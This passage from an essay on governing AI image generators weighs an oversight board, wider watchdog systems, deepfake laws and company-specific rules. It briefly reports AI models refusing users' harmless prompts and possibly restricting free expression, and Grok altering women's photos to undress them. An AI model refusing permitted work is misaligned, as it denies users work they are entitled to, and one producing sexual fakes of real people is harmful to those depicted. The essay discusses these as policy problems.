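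Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the Board's members, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should learn from social media's experience before a disaster forces them to. They have an obvious interest in the idea, but it has merit. A similar board for image generators could hear appeals from users whose harmless prompts a company had refused and from people whose likeness someone had used. It would be less effective at finding problems in private chats, because the person depicted may never see the picture.

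No other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board by July 2026, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The Board depends on Meta for its funding, which might make competitors wary. An article in Just Security acknowledges the Board's flaws and proposes a wider system that would also include watchdog groups, academic labs and councils of users. One company would find it harder to control more reviewers. But unless some could issue binding orders, they would face the same problem the Board did with Meta's answer on feasibility.

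### Legislation and the right to differ

Unlike any of these proposals, a law can bind a company that doesn't want to cooperate. It also protects people who never agreed to a generator's terms. The case for a law is strongest for sexual fakes of real people, where the harm is serious and the polls are lopsided, and many countries already have laws on intimate images.

The case is weaker for political pictures, because the politicians who write the law are also the people in the cartoons. In a January 2026 survey, FIRE (2026) found that 72 percent of Americans were concerned that laws restricting AI content could be used to suppress criticism of elected officials. Many of them presumably also want AI companies to stop making realistic pictures of those officials, which is consistent, since someone can want a company to refuse a picture without wanting the picture to be illegal. The Future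 of Free Speech considers the United States the most protective country for AI expression, but warns that a patchwork of state laws on political deepfakes could change that.

There is also a case for letting companies set different rules. A newspaper can refuse to print a cartoon that its competitor puts on the front page, and few people think a public vote should settle the matter. If image generators differ, an illustrator can choose one that suits her work. A mistake like Gemini's also affects only one company's users, while a mistake in a single standard, even a democratic one, would affect every product that followed it.

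This argument holds only if companies publish their rules, because people can't choose between policies they can't read. It is also much weaker for pictures of real people, since the women whose photos Grok altered to undress them didn't choose the generator.
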